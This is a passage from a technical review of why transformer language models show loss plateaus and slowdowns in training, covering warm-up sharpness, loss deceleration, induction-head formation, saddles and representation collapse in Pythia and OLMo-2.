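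Chen and colleagues explain this as competition between two strategies. When they used a penalty to suppress syntactic attention, the loss curve had a separate break at around step 6,000, well before the usual drop. At that point the model was getting better at using long contexts, and its attention depended less on how close a word was. Removing the penalty in the middle of this change produced the worst models. Text offers several ways to lower the loss, unlike a task with a single rule, so a model that cannot use one may use another.

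A change in the learning rate does not explain the usual drop, since warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate rises to its peak, had ended at step 10,000. The drop also appeared when Chen and colleagues plotted the loss against how far the weights had moved instead of the number of steps. Neither result explains why the heads took about 20,000 steps to find grammatical relations.

### The plateau at the end of warm-up

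A warm-up that is too short can produce a plateau. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained transformers with 93 and 170 million weights on educational web text and cut warm-up to 16 steps, or about 125 million tokens in batches of 7.8 million. The loss stopped falling around the end of warm-up at every peak learning rate they tried, from about 0.0005 to 0.008. At higher peaks, it spiked first.

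The explanation rests on sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves in the direction where it curves most. Suppose that the loss in this direction is ½sx², where s is the sharpness and x is the distance from the bottom. The gradient is sx, so one training step with learning rate η gives

x(t+1) = (1 − ηs) x(t)

If s is 100, a learning rate η of 0.01 takes x to zero in one step. At 0.02, x changes sign at each step but keeps its size, so the weights jump from one side of the valley to the other and the loss stays the same. At 0.03, x doubles in size and the loss quadruples with every step. Training is therefore stable only while η is below 2/s, and progress can stall as η approaches that limit.

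Zhou and colleagues found that sharpness was very low at the start, jumped after the first update and then fell steeply. A short warm-up brings the learning rate to its peak while sharpness is still high, and the loss stops falling until the loss surface flattens enough for that learning rate to be safe. The remedy is a longer warm-up. The best warm-up length grew in proportion to the peak learning rate up to about 0.004, but it was 1,024 steps at both 0.004 and 0.008.

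The optimiser in these runs, AdamW, rescales the step for each weight, so the exact limit depends on the curvature after rescaling. Zhou and colleagues report a fall in the raw curvature, which fits their explanation but doesn't show that the runs were at the limit when they stalled.

Even so, this is a true loss plateau in text training, and it is caused by the optimisation. A network whose heads already had the right attention patterns could still overshoot if its learning rate rose too fast. When the loss flattens early in a text run, it therefore makes sense to repeat the run with a longer warm-up before looking for a mechanism in the attention heads. If the plateau disappears, the step size probably caused it.

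### Loss deceleration

A later slowdown occurs even with an ordinary warm-up. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) plotted loss against training steps with both axes logarithmic. The curve was close to two straight lines, a steep one followed by a much shallower one. They call the bend between the lines loss deceleration.

They trained six models with 14 to 472 million weights, using batches of about 0.5 million tokens. The bend came between steps 4,600 and 6,000, or after roughly 2.3 to 3 billion tokens. In the smallest model, doubling the number of steps lowered the loss by about 11% before the bend and by less than 1% after it. In the largest, the reductions were about 15% and 2.4%. The published training curves of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, have the same shape. Larger models generally reached a lower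 loss before the bend, and their improvement slowed less after it.

Learning slows at the bend, whereas it speeds up at the end of a synthetic plateau and at the induction bump. The bend and the bump occur at similar token counts, but that alone is weak evidence that they are connected.

Mircea and colleagues attribute the bend to what they call zero-sum learning: an update that improves some tokens makes others worse. They measure this as

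D = 1 − |Σ Δℓ(i)| / Σ |Δℓ(i)|

where Δℓ(i) is the change in the loss on token i between two checkpoints. If every token improves, D is 0. If one token improves by 0.5 nats and another gets worse by 0.4, most of the gain cancels out and D is 0.89.

Cancellation between individual changes in loss accounts for most of the slowdown during deceleration. The change in the average loss equals the average size of the individual changes multiplied by 1 − D, the fraction left after cancellation. During deceleration, the average size fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which alone would slow progress by a factor of 1.5. Over the same period, D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, so 1 − D fell from 0.5 to 0.05, which alone would slow progress by a factor of 10.

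Overshooting does not seem to cause this slowdown. Sharpness had peaked and was already falling when the slowdown began, in line with what Zhou and colleagues saw. Afterward, the losses on individual tokens changed almost exactly as their gradients predicted, which would not happen if the steps were overshooting narrow valleys in the loss. The tokens' gradients pointed in opposing directions.

How much this opposition explains is debatable. Wherever the total gradient is zero, the gradients of the individual tokens must cancel, so strong opposition is partly another description of slow progress. A direct test would be to reduce the opposition during training and see whether the bend moves. Mircea and colleagues did not do this, though they suggest that reducing the opposition might improve models without making them larger.

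Whatever its cause, the bend involves how the weight changes that would reduce the loss on each training example combine across all the examples. A theory of how one attention head learns to attend to the right position doesn't address that. Synthetic tasks with a single rule may also be poorly suited to studying the bend, because mostly the same weight change would reduce the loss on all their examples.

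Training after the bend can improve a model more than the drop in loss indicates. On several standard tests, the 1-billion-weight OLMo model typically did better after its bend than the 7-billion-weight model did at the same loss before or during its own bend.

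## How does near-uniform attention produce a plateau, and does the account fit text?

Learning is slow while attention is near-uniform because the output weights and the attention weights depend on each other to learn. The output weights turn what an attention head retrieves into a prediction, and they get only a weak signal while the head retrieves an average over tokens. The attention weights get no useful signal until the output weights can use the right token to make a prediction. Researchers have worked out this loop in detail on synthetic tasks. It applies only partly to text, mainly because a language model can learn a lot without informative attention.

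### A task with one relevant token

The simplest derivation is by Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*. In their task, single-location regression, the model receives T random vectors x(1) to x(T), each with d components. The correct output is W\*x(T), where W\* is a fixed matrix. Only the last vector matters, and the model has to discover this as well as the matrix. It consists of a stripped-down attention layer:

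y = W · Σ A(t) x(t)

Here W is the matrix of output weights, and the A(t) are softmax attention weights computed from one learned score per position. Attention therefore depends only on position, not content. The loss is half the average squared distance between y and the correct output.

W starts at zero and all scores start equal, so each position gets a weight of 1/T. Zucchet and colleagues also assume gradient descent in infinitely small steps on unlimited data. Two numbers then describe the whole model. One is w, which measures how far W has moved towards W\*. It starts at 0 and has a target of √d. The other is Δ, the gap between the score of the last position and the score of any other position. It also starts at 0, and it fixes the attention A on the last position:

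A = 1 / (1 + (T − 1)e^(−Δ))

The two numbers change over time t as follows:

dw/dt = A(√d − Aw)/d − (1 − A)²w / (d(T − 1))

dΔ/dt = A(1 − A) · [w(√d − Aw)/d + (1 − A)w² / (d(T − 1))]

In each equation, the term with √d is the signal from the last vector, and the other comes from the irrelevant vectors.

At the start, w is 0, so the right-hand side of the second equation is 0 and attention doesn't change. The output weights turn every vector into zero, so it makes no difference where the head attends. The output weights do grow, but at first only at a rate of 1/(√d·T), because the last vector makes up just 1/T of the average. As w grows, attending to the last vector begins to lower the loss, so Δ and A rise. A higher A makes w grow faster, which in turn speeds up the rise in A.

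The loss barely falls during the early part of this process. If W reached its best value while attention stayed uniform, the loss would fall by only about 1/T of its initial value, which is 0.2% for a sequence of 512 vectors. Nearly all of the improvement requires both W and attention to change.

### How long the plateau lasts

To estimate the plateau length, Zucchet and colleagues replace the two equations with a linear approximation near the starting point. With r = 1/(√d·T), it reads

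dw/dt = r(1 + Δ)

dΔ/dt = rw

and has the solution w = sinh(rt), Δ = cosh(rt) − 1. Early on, w grows like rt but Δ only like (rt)²/2, so the output weights lead and attention follows. The loss is then approximately ½(1 − r·sinh(2rt)). Suppose that the plateau ends when the loss has fallen by a fraction ε of its initial value. The escape time is

t ≈ (√d·T/2) · ln(ε·√d·T)

(Solving the linear equations exactly gives 2ε in the logarithm, which adds less than a tenth in the examples below.)

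If d = 64, ε = 0.8 and T = 512, then √d·T is 8 × 512 = 4,096, and the escape time is 2,048 × ln(3,277), or about 16,600 time units. Doubling the sequence length to T = 1,024 slightly more than doubles the plateau, to about 36,000 time units. A time unit corresponds to one training step at a learning rate of 1, or to 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

The formula captures the scaling well but overestimates the plateau itself. While A is small, it is about e^Δ/T, so it grows exponentially with Δ, and the linear approximation leaves this out. If the exponential stays in and the small terms from the irrelevant vectors drop out, the equations give Δ = w²/2 and a plateau of about

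√d·T · ∫ e^(−w²/2) dw = √(π/2) · √d·T ≈ 1.25 · √d·T

where the integral runs from 0 to infinity. For T = 512 this is about 5,100 time units. The power law that Zucchet and colleagues fitted to their simulations gives about 5,600, a third of what the linear formula predicts.

In the same equations, the plateau is about ten times shorter if the output weights W start at their best value and attention starts uniform. Attention then becomes concentrated after roughly T time units, or about 500 in this example. If all attention is on the last position from the start, there is no plateau, and w approaches its target smoothly while the loss falls by 80% in about 50 time units.

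### The three parts of an induction head

An induction head is harder to learn because it needs two attention patterns in different layers. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived how gradient descent produces these patterns in a small two-layer model without MLPs. Each sequence contains N item-label pairs followed by one of the items again, and the model has to produce that item's label. The items and labels are new random vectors in each sequence, so memorising them doesn't help.

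The model has 28D² weights, where D is the length of the vectors. Muşat and colleagues prove that training nevertheless stays within a 19-dimensional part of weight space, provided that all weights start at zero, the data are unlimited, and the vectors favour no direction. In their experiments, only three of the 19 dimensions had grown large by the end:

- α makes each label attend to the item just before it, as a previous-token head does.
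- β makes the final item attend to the label that has stored a matching item.
- γ copies the label found in this way to the output.

A model that could change only these three numbers learned the task slightly faster than one with all 19.

Under some further assumptions, such as orthogonal inputs, Muşat and colleagues prove that γ always emerges first, then β, then α. Copying (γ) comes first because even untrained attention returns an average of the context, which includes the right label, so the signal for γ is weak, about 1/N, but not zero. The signal for β is weaker still, about 1/N², because both layers are averaging: the first stores the matching item only faintly, and the second attends to it only slightly. Once β and γ are in place, α gets a strong signal and follows quickly. The time needed to form a complete induction head grows with the square of N.

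The lead of γ corresponds to the lead of w in single-location regression. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) also finds a setting in which attention can lag behind the output layer.

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) had already described an induction head with three parameters by writing down the attention scores directly. Muşat and colleagues match these parameters one to one with their own and also describe how gradient descent learns them.

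### Learning the parts together

Mathematical models like these suggest which parts hold each other back, and experiments can test this directly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences with two labelled images of handwritten characters and a third image to classify. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to read them from the context. The loss stayed at ln 2 (0.69 nats) for a long time because the model had narrowed the answer to the two labels in the context but was still guessing between them.

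Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping, which fixes some of the network's activations throughout training at the values a finished component would produce, while the rest of the network learns.

| What the network received ready-made | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| The previous-token attention pattern | Plateau and a change of similar shape |
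| The whole job of the first layer | Plateau, then a sharper change lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| The first layer and copying to the output | Close to a smooth exponential |
| The first layer and matching | Smooth exponential |

They conclude that the first layer, matching in the second layer, and copying have to develop together. More image classes slowed matching, and more possible labels slowed copying.

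Attention alone does not easily explain the second row of the table, where supplying a perfect previous-token pattern left the plateau largely intact because the network still had several other parts to learn. Nor does it easily explain the abrupt change in the one-layer smeared-key models of Olsson and colleagues.

Singh and colleagues explain the plateau with a toy model whose output is the product of three learned vectors. Replacing the vectors with single numbers a, b and c shows why the number of factors matters so much. Let the loss be ½(1 − abc)². Training then changes a at a rate of roughly b times c, which is close to zero when both are small. If all three numbers start at 0.01, each grows at a rate of about its own square and takes about 98 time units to reach 0.5. With only two numbers, each grows at a rate about equal to its own size and reaches 0.5 in about 4 time units.

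### Why training pauses at shorter n-grams

Plateaus can also come later, once a model has found a partial solution. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains with two or three possible tokens. Every sequence came from a different chain, so the model had to estimate from the sequence itself how often each token follows another.

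The models first predicted all tokens with equal probability, then moved to an in-context unigram strategy, which predicts each token in proportion to how often it has appeared in the sequence so far. The loss stayed close to the level of this strategy for a long time, then dropped quickly to nearly the best possible value as the models began to count pairs of tokens. In sequences where each token depended on the previous two, the loss also paused at the level of the pair-counting strategy.

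The unigram strategy relies on uniform attention, because averaging the tokens seen so far amounts to counting them. This strategy seems to delay the better solution. When Edelman and colleagues changed the training data so that unigram counts carried no information, the models learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of data. In a simplified version of the model, the gradient at first pushes the first layer to attend to the current token, which leads towards the unigram strategy. It pushes that layer to attend to the previous token only after the second layer has begun to align with the solution.

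Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) explain in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* why training slows at such partial solutions. They show that the gradient of the loss is an average, over all contexts, of the prediction error multiplied by how much a change in the weights would change the prediction. At a partial solution, large errors can cancel in this average.

Suppose the token after A depends on the token before A. After C A, the next token is B 90% of the time, and after D A it is B 10% of the time. If both contexts are equally common, a model that looks only at A gives B a probability of 50%, which is 40 percentage points too low in the first context and 40 too high in the second. Any weight change that affects both contexts alike helps in one as much as it hurts in the other. To tell the contexts apart, the model needs a head that attends to the token before A and weights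 in the next layer that use the head's output. In the partial solution that Varre and colleagues construct, both are zero, so changing only one of them has no effect.

Varre and colleagues' result holds for an n-gram of any length and all the shorter ones. They call these solutions near-stationary because the gradient disappears completely only as the sequences become infinitely long and the attention weights infinitely large.

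They also trained a model with two first-layer heads on sequences of 32 tokens in which each token depended on the previous two. Both heads started with uniform attention. During the later plateau, both attended to the previous token, and the plateau ended when one of them shifted to the token before that. Attention was already sharp during this plateau, so not every plateau involves near-uniform attention. The model may instead be missing one attention pattern while others are fully formed.

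### Saddles and regions of small gradient

Some slow regions in these models have a small but nonzero gradient, so they are not saddles, though they look the same as saddles on a graph.

Zucchet and colleagues describe the start of training in single-location regression as close to an unstable fixed point, a state where nothing changes but from which any small deviation grows. The linear equations have such a point at w = 0 and Δ = −1. The full equations have none at any finite Δ, because w has a positive rate of change when it is 0, and the rates of change of w and Δ cannot both be zero when it is not. The model is therefore moving slowly down a shallow slope from the start.

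By contrast, *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds a true saddle in a one-layer transformer. In its data, the next token repeats the current one with a fixed probability and is otherwise drawn from a fixed distribution in which one token is more common than the rest. When training starts from very small random weights, the embedding and output weights grow first, in a direction set by the token frequencies. Attention barely changes, because the part of the gradient that would change it is zero at the origin, where all weights are zero.

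The model then approaches a point where it predicts every token at its overall frequency, whatever the context. In the limit of unlimited data and long contexts, the gradient at this point is exactly zero. A small deviation grows only in the direction that changes the attention weights, so the next improvement has to come from attention.

| Model | Where training slows down | Gradient at that point |
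|---|---|---|
| Single-location regression (Zucchet and colleagues) | Uniform attention, output weights at zero | Small, about 1/(√d·T) |
| Product of three vectors (Singh and colleagues) | All three vectors at zero | Exactly zero, a saddle |
| In-context n-grams (Varre and colleagues) | Correct predictions from a shorter n-gram | Tends to zero for long sequences and large attention weights |
| One-layer transformer (Chen, Lin and colleagues) | Predictions equal to token frequencies | Exactly zero, a saddle |

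The plateau's length depends on different factors at a saddle and on a shallow slope. A model exactly at a saddle stays there unless something disturbs it, and a model that starts closer to the saddle takes longer to leave. Smaller initial attention weights should therefore lengthen the plateau. On a shallow slope, the model leaves even if these weights start at exactly zero, and the sequence length and dimension determine how long it takes.

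In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) varied the initial attention weights in a task where the next token depends on three groups of earlier positions, some more important than others. Smaller initial weights slowed learning. When all attention weights started at exactly zero, the heads stayed identical, so the model learned the most important pattern and then stopped improving. A single head can move away from uniform attention even when its weights start at zero, but several heads need some initial difference to learn different patterns.

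In a language model, random variation between training batches also disturbs training. Varre and colleagues leave open whether this noise or the curvature of the loss ends a plateau. The loss curve from a single text run is not enough to tell which, but comparing runs with different initial attention weights could help.

### Do the assumptions hold for text?

Near-uniform attention describes a language model well at the start of training. Zucchet and colleagues argue that initialising the output weights to zero is also a reasonable approximation, because a large random matrix is almost perpendicular to W\* and its irrelevant part decays quickly.

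The larger problem is that a language model is no longer in this state when its induction heads form. By then it has usually trained on at least a billion tokens. The small text model that Hoogland and colleagues studied had already learned common sequences of three and four tokens. A formula that measures time from uniform attention and zero output weights therefore describes a different situation from the one just before the induction bump. The near-stationary n-gram solutions may be a closer match, since they describe a model that has already learned something.

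The assumption of **unlimited data** fits better, because pretraining mostly uses fresh text. But a pattern that occurs once in a million words has relatively few examples even in a very large corpus. When Yüksel and colleagues reduced the training data, their models went through fewer stages and never properly learned the less important patterns. The mathematical models also use plain gradient descent, whereas language models use optimisers such as Adam that rescale each step. Zucchet and colleagues found that switching from Adam to plain gradient descent made the plateau much longer in a small transformer trained on a version of single-location regression.

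**Isotropic tokens.** Single-location regression draws its vectors equally from all directions, and the proofs by Muşat and colleagues and by Yüksel and colleagues rely on similar assumptions. The uneven word frequencies of text break this assumption. Zucchet and colleagues tested a mild departure by replacing the relevant vector with one fixed vector in a proportion p of the sequences. The plateau length is then proportional to

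√d·T / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

For d = 64 and p = 0.5, the denominator is about 4, so the plateau is four times shorter. The model learns the output weights for the common vector first. This increases attention to the right position, which then helps the model learn all the other vectors.

Uneven frequencies can also delay learning. In the model by Chen, Lin and colleagues, attention first shifts towards the most frequent token because of its frequency, and this preference fades as the embeddings adapt. In English text, the equivalent would be heads that attend to words like "the" before more useful tokens. In experiments by Edelman and colleagues, the unigram strategy also delayed learning. It is therefore unclear from theory alone whether word frequencies lengthen or shorten the wait for induction heads in text.

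In the task by Muşat and colleagues, finding the previous token is useful only as a step towards matching, so α can rise only after β and γ. In text, attending to the previous token is useful in itself because it helps predict common three-token sequences. That may explain why Hoogland and colleagues saw the opposite order, with previous-token heads starting to form before induction heads. The predicted order does not seem to carry over to text, although the comparison is imperfect because a parameter passing ½ in a mathematical model is not the same as a head scoring highly on a test.

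Learning other skills could also train the output weights, since turning a token's representation into a prediction of that token is useful for many parts of language modeling. If the model learns to do this before induction heads begin to form, the slowest step in single-location regression is already complete, and the remaining wait should be much shorter than the formula implies. Zucchet and colleagues propose something similar for a synthetic recall task, where they suspect that the residual stream already performs most of the output weights' function.

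### Why text may show a bump instead of a plateau

In single-location regression, a model with uniform attention can lower its loss by only 0.2%. A language model can lower its loss far more without informative attention, because it can go through the unigram and bigram stages without it.

The one-layer transformer of Chen, Lin and colleagues connects the two cases. It learns token frequencies while its attention is still frozen, so its loss falls before the plateau at the saddle. They report that experiments on text from Wikipedia and on simple children's stories show the stages their theory predicts. But their model has no residual connection around the attention layer, so all information about the current token has to pass through attention. Once the model has learned the frequencies, its loss stays flat until its attention starts to change. An ordinary transformer also carries the current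 token forward in the residual stream, so it can go on to learn which tokens tend to follow that token.

Suppose a language model's loss is falling by 0.1 nats per billion tokens as it improves on short sequences. Its induction heads then form and lower the loss by another 0.1 nats over the next billion tokens. The loss falls twice as fast during that period, and then the rate drops back. The total loss curve has a bump but no plateau before it, even if the loss on repeated names had hardly moved until then.

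This would reconcile the synthetic account with Olsson and colleagues' curves, in which the loss was already falling before the bump. It also predicts a small early gain from context, since uniform attention is enough to raise the probability of tokens that have already appeared. The in-context learning score shows such a gain before it jumps.

But the argument also makes the attention account hard to refute. If other learning can hide any plateau in a single skill, then a smoothly falling total loss is no evidence against such a plateau. A bump in the total loss is only weak evidence for one.

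A more specific test would check the order in which the parts of the circuit develop. If attention lags behind the output weights during training on text, as it does in these models, the heads that later perform induction should begin to raise the probability of the tokens they attend to before their prefix-matching scores rise. Hoogland and colleagues found an early change in such heads, but it concerns the connection between the two layers and doesn't show whether copying to the output also develops before prefix matching.

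## Do repetitive outputs in early language models signal the same kind of plateau?

Gopalani and Hu found two easily measured signs of a plateau in small transformers trained on synthetic tasks. The model repeatedly outputs the same token, and its hidden states at different positions point in nearly the same direction. They also found both signs in language models during the first steps of pretraining, which could mean that language models go through the same kind of plateau. But a model that has learned only how common each token is would show the same two signs while its loss was falling fast.

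### Repetition and collapse on the neighbouring-sums task

In the neighbouring-sums task, the model copies the first of sixteen random numbers and then adds each pair of neighbours modulo 17. Gopalani and Hu tracked three quantities as it learned. Repetition frequency is the share of outputs that equal the next output:

ρ = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ 1[y(i) = y(i+1)]

Here n is the number of outputs, the sum runs from i = 1 to n − 1, and 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. The second quantity is the cosine similarity of the hidden states h(i) and h(j) at two output positions:

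cos(i,j) = h(i)·h(j) / (‖h(i)‖ ‖h(j)‖)

It is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Gopalani and Hu average it over all pairs of output positions, leaving out the first position. The third quantity, attention progress, is the share of attention that falls on the right positions:

APM = Σ(Ω) |A(i,j)| / Σ(all) |A(i,j)|

where Ω is the set of position pairs in the ideal attention pattern. The formula uses absolute values because weights in linear attention can be negative.

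Attention progress, repetition frequency and similarity are all low at the start. Within about 50 steps, repetition frequency climbs to about 0.8 and similarity to about 0.95. Gopalani and Hu call these effects repetition bias and representation collapse. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely falls, but attention progress rises noticeably while repetition and similarity decline. Then the loss drops, and attention progress ends near 0.8.

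The first output, a plain copy, is an exception to the collapse. The model gets it right early, while it still fails on the sums. Gopalani and Hu also found partial solutions like this on other tasks. A model learning to add two four-digit numbers first learned the leading digit of the answer, which is always 0 or 1. A model learning to rearrange a sequence first copied the right numbers in the wrong order. On simple copying and reversing, the plateau was very short and both signs were weaker.

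A model's output can be repetitive even if no token appears twice in a row. In the prefix-sum task, each output is the running total of the inputs modulo 17. No input is 0, so the total always changes and the correct output never has consecutive repeats. The model's output had none either, but it used only a few different tokens. To measure this, Gopalani and Hu computed the entropy of each output sequence, Σ p(v) ln(1/p(v)), where p(v) is the share of outputs equal to token v. A sequence that alternates between two tokens has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, and one with sixteen different tokens has an entropy of ln 16, or 2.77. Early in training, the entropy of the model's outputs fell far below that of the correct answers, and similarity rose to about 0.8.

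Gopalani and Hu also trained a model on a task where every output equals the first input. One training step raised similarity to about 0.5, and the loss showed no noticeable plateau. They conclude that repetitive sequences are easy for a transformer to learn, which is probably why it starts with them. The result also means repetition and parallel hidden states can occur without a loss plateau.

### What happens when attention changes

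Gopalani and Hu tested whether attention was responsible by multiplying the attention weights at the correct positions by a constant during training. In other runs, they froze parts taken from a fully trained model and trained the rest from scratch.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Correct attention × 10 from the start | Faster learning; similarity peaks briefly at about 0.6 |
| Correct attention × 10 from step 25, 50 or 75 | Similarity drops at once, then repetition falls |
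| Correct attention × 0.5 or × 0.2 from the start | Longer plateau, with prolonged repetition and collapse |
| Trained embeddings, queries and keys | No significant plateau; similarity about 0.45 |
| The same, plus the rest of the attention layer | Slightly faster still; similarity about 0.15 |
| Trained MLP | Plateau, repetition and collapse remain |
| Trained embeddings and output layer | Plateau, repetition and collapse remain |

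This is strong evidence that slow learning of the attention pattern prolongs the plateau on this task.

The evidence that the collapse itself keeps the loss high is weaker, because no intervention changed similarity directly. Each one changed the attention layer or another part of the network, and similarity and repetition changed as a result. In the one-layer model, Gopalani and Hu measured similarity just before and just after the attention layer and found the collapse only after it. The vectors the head receives stay distinct, so it still has the information it needs to find the right positions. The collapse therefore looks more like a symptom of poor attention than a cause. It could do more harm in models with several layers, because later heads receive hidden states that earlier layers have already made similar.

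### The same signs in Pythia and OLMo-2

Gopalani and Hu then examined early public checkpoints of two language model families, Pythia and OLMo-2. They gave 100 school science questions from ARC-Easy to Pythia models with 14 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion weights. They had each model generate eight tokens per question and compared the last-layer hidden states for those tokens. Average similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. For many questions, the model repeated one token, such as a newline. In OLMo-2 7B, similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest public checkpoint, and about 0.43 at the next one, step 600.

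So the signs appear in language models as well as toy models. But Gopalani and Hu altered attention only in their small transformers, and they did not show that the collapse in the language models coincided with a plateau in the loss. A later section covers experiments that patch attention in Pythia.

Other measurements suggest there was no such plateau. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) followed Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with five seeds per size. Until about step 16, the models gave all tokens roughly equal probability. By about step 256, their predictions were close to the tokens' overall frequencies, and from then until about step 2,000 they moved away from those frequencies as the models began to use context. The loss fell throughout. The checkpoints in this period were at powers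 of two, so they could have missed a short plateau but not a long one.

The fall in loss is also large. In *Force without transmission*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) report experiments on web text in which a predictor that knows only token frequencies has a loss of 7.64 nats. Uniform guessing over the same vocabulary gives about 10.8. Learning token frequencies therefore lowers a language model's loss by around 3 nats, whereas the loss on the neighbouring sums hardly moves while the model repeats itself.

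### What a model that knows only word frequencies would do

Suppose a model predicts exactly like a unigram model, from token frequencies alone. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, it outputs the most common token every time. Its hidden states will also tend to be alike. The output layer computes token scores as W h(i), where W is the matrix of output weights and h(i) is the hidden state at position i. The simplest way to get the same scores at every position is to have the same h(i) at every position, which gives a cosine similarity of 1 between hidden states.

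Real models produce such text. Chang and colleagues generated completions from their 124-million-weight models and found that at step 100, 99.8% of the output tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. They sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which exaggerates differences in probability, so a token twice as probable as another comes up about ten times as often. By step 1,000 the models produced short phrases, and 86.5% of completions contained "of the first". This also fits a model that relies on frequencies. If the next token depends only on the current one, greedy decoding must eventually return to a token it has already produced, and then it repeats the same loop forever.

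Networks without attention heads also go through the unigram stage, so the stage doesn't require attention. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that it was especially pronounced in LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time.

The way training works also gives a reason for hidden states to move together. A training step that lowers the loss at position i pushes h(i) in the direction

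Wᵀ(y(i) − p(i))

where y(i) is a vector with a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and p(i) is the vector of predicted probabilities. At the start, p(i) is close to u, the same probability for every token. The average of y(i) over many positions is f, the vector of token frequencies. The average push is therefore Wᵀ(f − u), which is the same at every position. The rest of the push depends on which token comes next in a particular text, and the model can't predict that yet.

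*Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (Reddy, Sabatini and Safaai, 2026) studies this shared push in small image classifiers without attention. The training method sends the output error to each layer through fixed random weights. The hidden states for different images became nearly parallel, and the loss stalled for several hundred steps near that of a predictor that uses only the class frequencies. Setting the output layer to match these frequencies before training suppressed the collapse and sped up learning. But matched networks trained with ordinary backpropagation, which language models use, passed through the same loss without stalling. Even when one class made up most of the data, the similarity between hidden states reached only 0.386 under backpropagation, compared with 0.938 with the random weights. The study shows that a shared error can cause collapse,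 but not that it is strong enough to do so in a language model.

The frequency explanation also fits much of the repetition on the neighbouring sums. Of the 256 input pairs, 16 sum to 0 modulo 17 and 15 sum to each of the other values. A model that ignores its inputs does best by giving every value nearly the same probability, with slightly more on 0, so with greedy decoding it would answer 0 every time. If it also copied the first number correctly, its repetition frequency would be 14/15, or 0.93, not far above the observed 0.8. In both settings, then, repetition may mean only that the model isn't yet using the relevant context.

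To escape the collapse on the neighbouring sums, a model must learn where to attend, because nothing at the current position reveals the answer. A language model can instead start making bigram predictions, which need only the current token. Its hidden states at "New" and "the" then have to differ, and the collapse weakens before any attention head has learned a useful pattern. The end of the collapse in Pythia or OLMo-2 is therefore not evidence that the model has just overcome an attention bottleneck.

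### Evidence from the geometry of hidden states

Average cosine similarity is a crude measure. Suppose that each hidden state is the sum of a shared vector m and an individual part, and that the individual parts are equally long and perpendicular to m and to one another. If the similarity is 0.95, the individual parts are still 23% as long as m, which is enough to carry a good deal of information.

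Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, found structure of this kind in Pythia. He sorted upcoming tokens into ten broad categories and measured the share of variation among hidden states that lay between categories. This share rose abruptly between steps 32 and 64, in the middle of the period when predictions approach token frequencies, and peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps. Subtracting the average vector before computing the mean cosine doesn't solve the problem because, as Abrahao proves, the mean cosine of K centred vectors of equal length is always −1/(K − 1), however they are arranged.

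A better measure is how many directions the hidden states use once their average has been subtracted. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, computed this effective rank as

exp(−Σ p(k) ln p(k))

where p(k) is the share of the variance along the k-th main direction. It is 1 if the hidden states differ along a single line, and it equals the number of dimensions if they vary equally in all directions. In OLMo-2 and Pythia, the effective rank fell rapidly while the learning rate was rising, and the models' outputs at that stage were repetitive and ignored context. The rank then grew two- to threefold as the predictions came to match short sequences in the training text. The loss fell almost without interruption.

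This confirms that the collapse is more than a large shared vector, since the differences between hidden states also come to span fewer directions. It also links the recovery to the learning of short sequences, as the frequency explanation predicts. Li and colleagues found a similar series of phases in a linear model with no attention, trained on classes of unequal frequency. Making the frequencies equal eliminated a later phase, in which the rank falls again, so this control doesn't isolate the cause of the early collapse. Li and colleagues describe their findings on language models as mainly correlational.

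For comparison, Hofmann and Mäder produced a collapse that does stop a language model from learning. They trained small transformers on web text and, after 1,500 steps, gradually weakened the residual connections to 2% of their normal strength. The hidden states converged on a single direction and attention became nearly uniform. The loss rose to between 7.55 and 7.63 nats, almost exactly the loss of the frequency-only predictor. None of the 18 networks recovered when training continued for 4,000 steps.

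The networks were stuck because their attention weights received almost no gradient. If all hidden states are alike, attending to one position instead of another doesn't change the output, so there is no gradient to shift attention. In 17 of the 18 networks, the gradient on the query and key weights was below 10⁻⁶ in every layer, compared with about 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks. Extra loss terms that rewarded more varied hidden states failed in all 40 runs of the main study. Restoring the residual connections let the gradient through immediately, and the hidden states then became varied again.

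In a second experiment, Hofmann and Mäder raised the learning rate 16-fold for 200 steps and left the residual connections intact. The hidden states again collapsed, within ten steps, but this time a usable gradient still reached the query and key weights, and all eight networks regained varied hidden states without help. So we can't tell from a collapse alone whether attention is stuck. Early collapse in ordinary pretraining looks more like the second case, because it passes without repair. Measuring the gradient on the query and key weights at early Pythia checkpoints would test this.

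### An experiment that would decide

Existing checkpoints allow a first test. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that a single direction in a language model's output space encodes token frequencies. In Pythia this direction is absent before training and appears within a few hundred steps. They split the final hidden state y into two perpendicular parts:

y = λd + c

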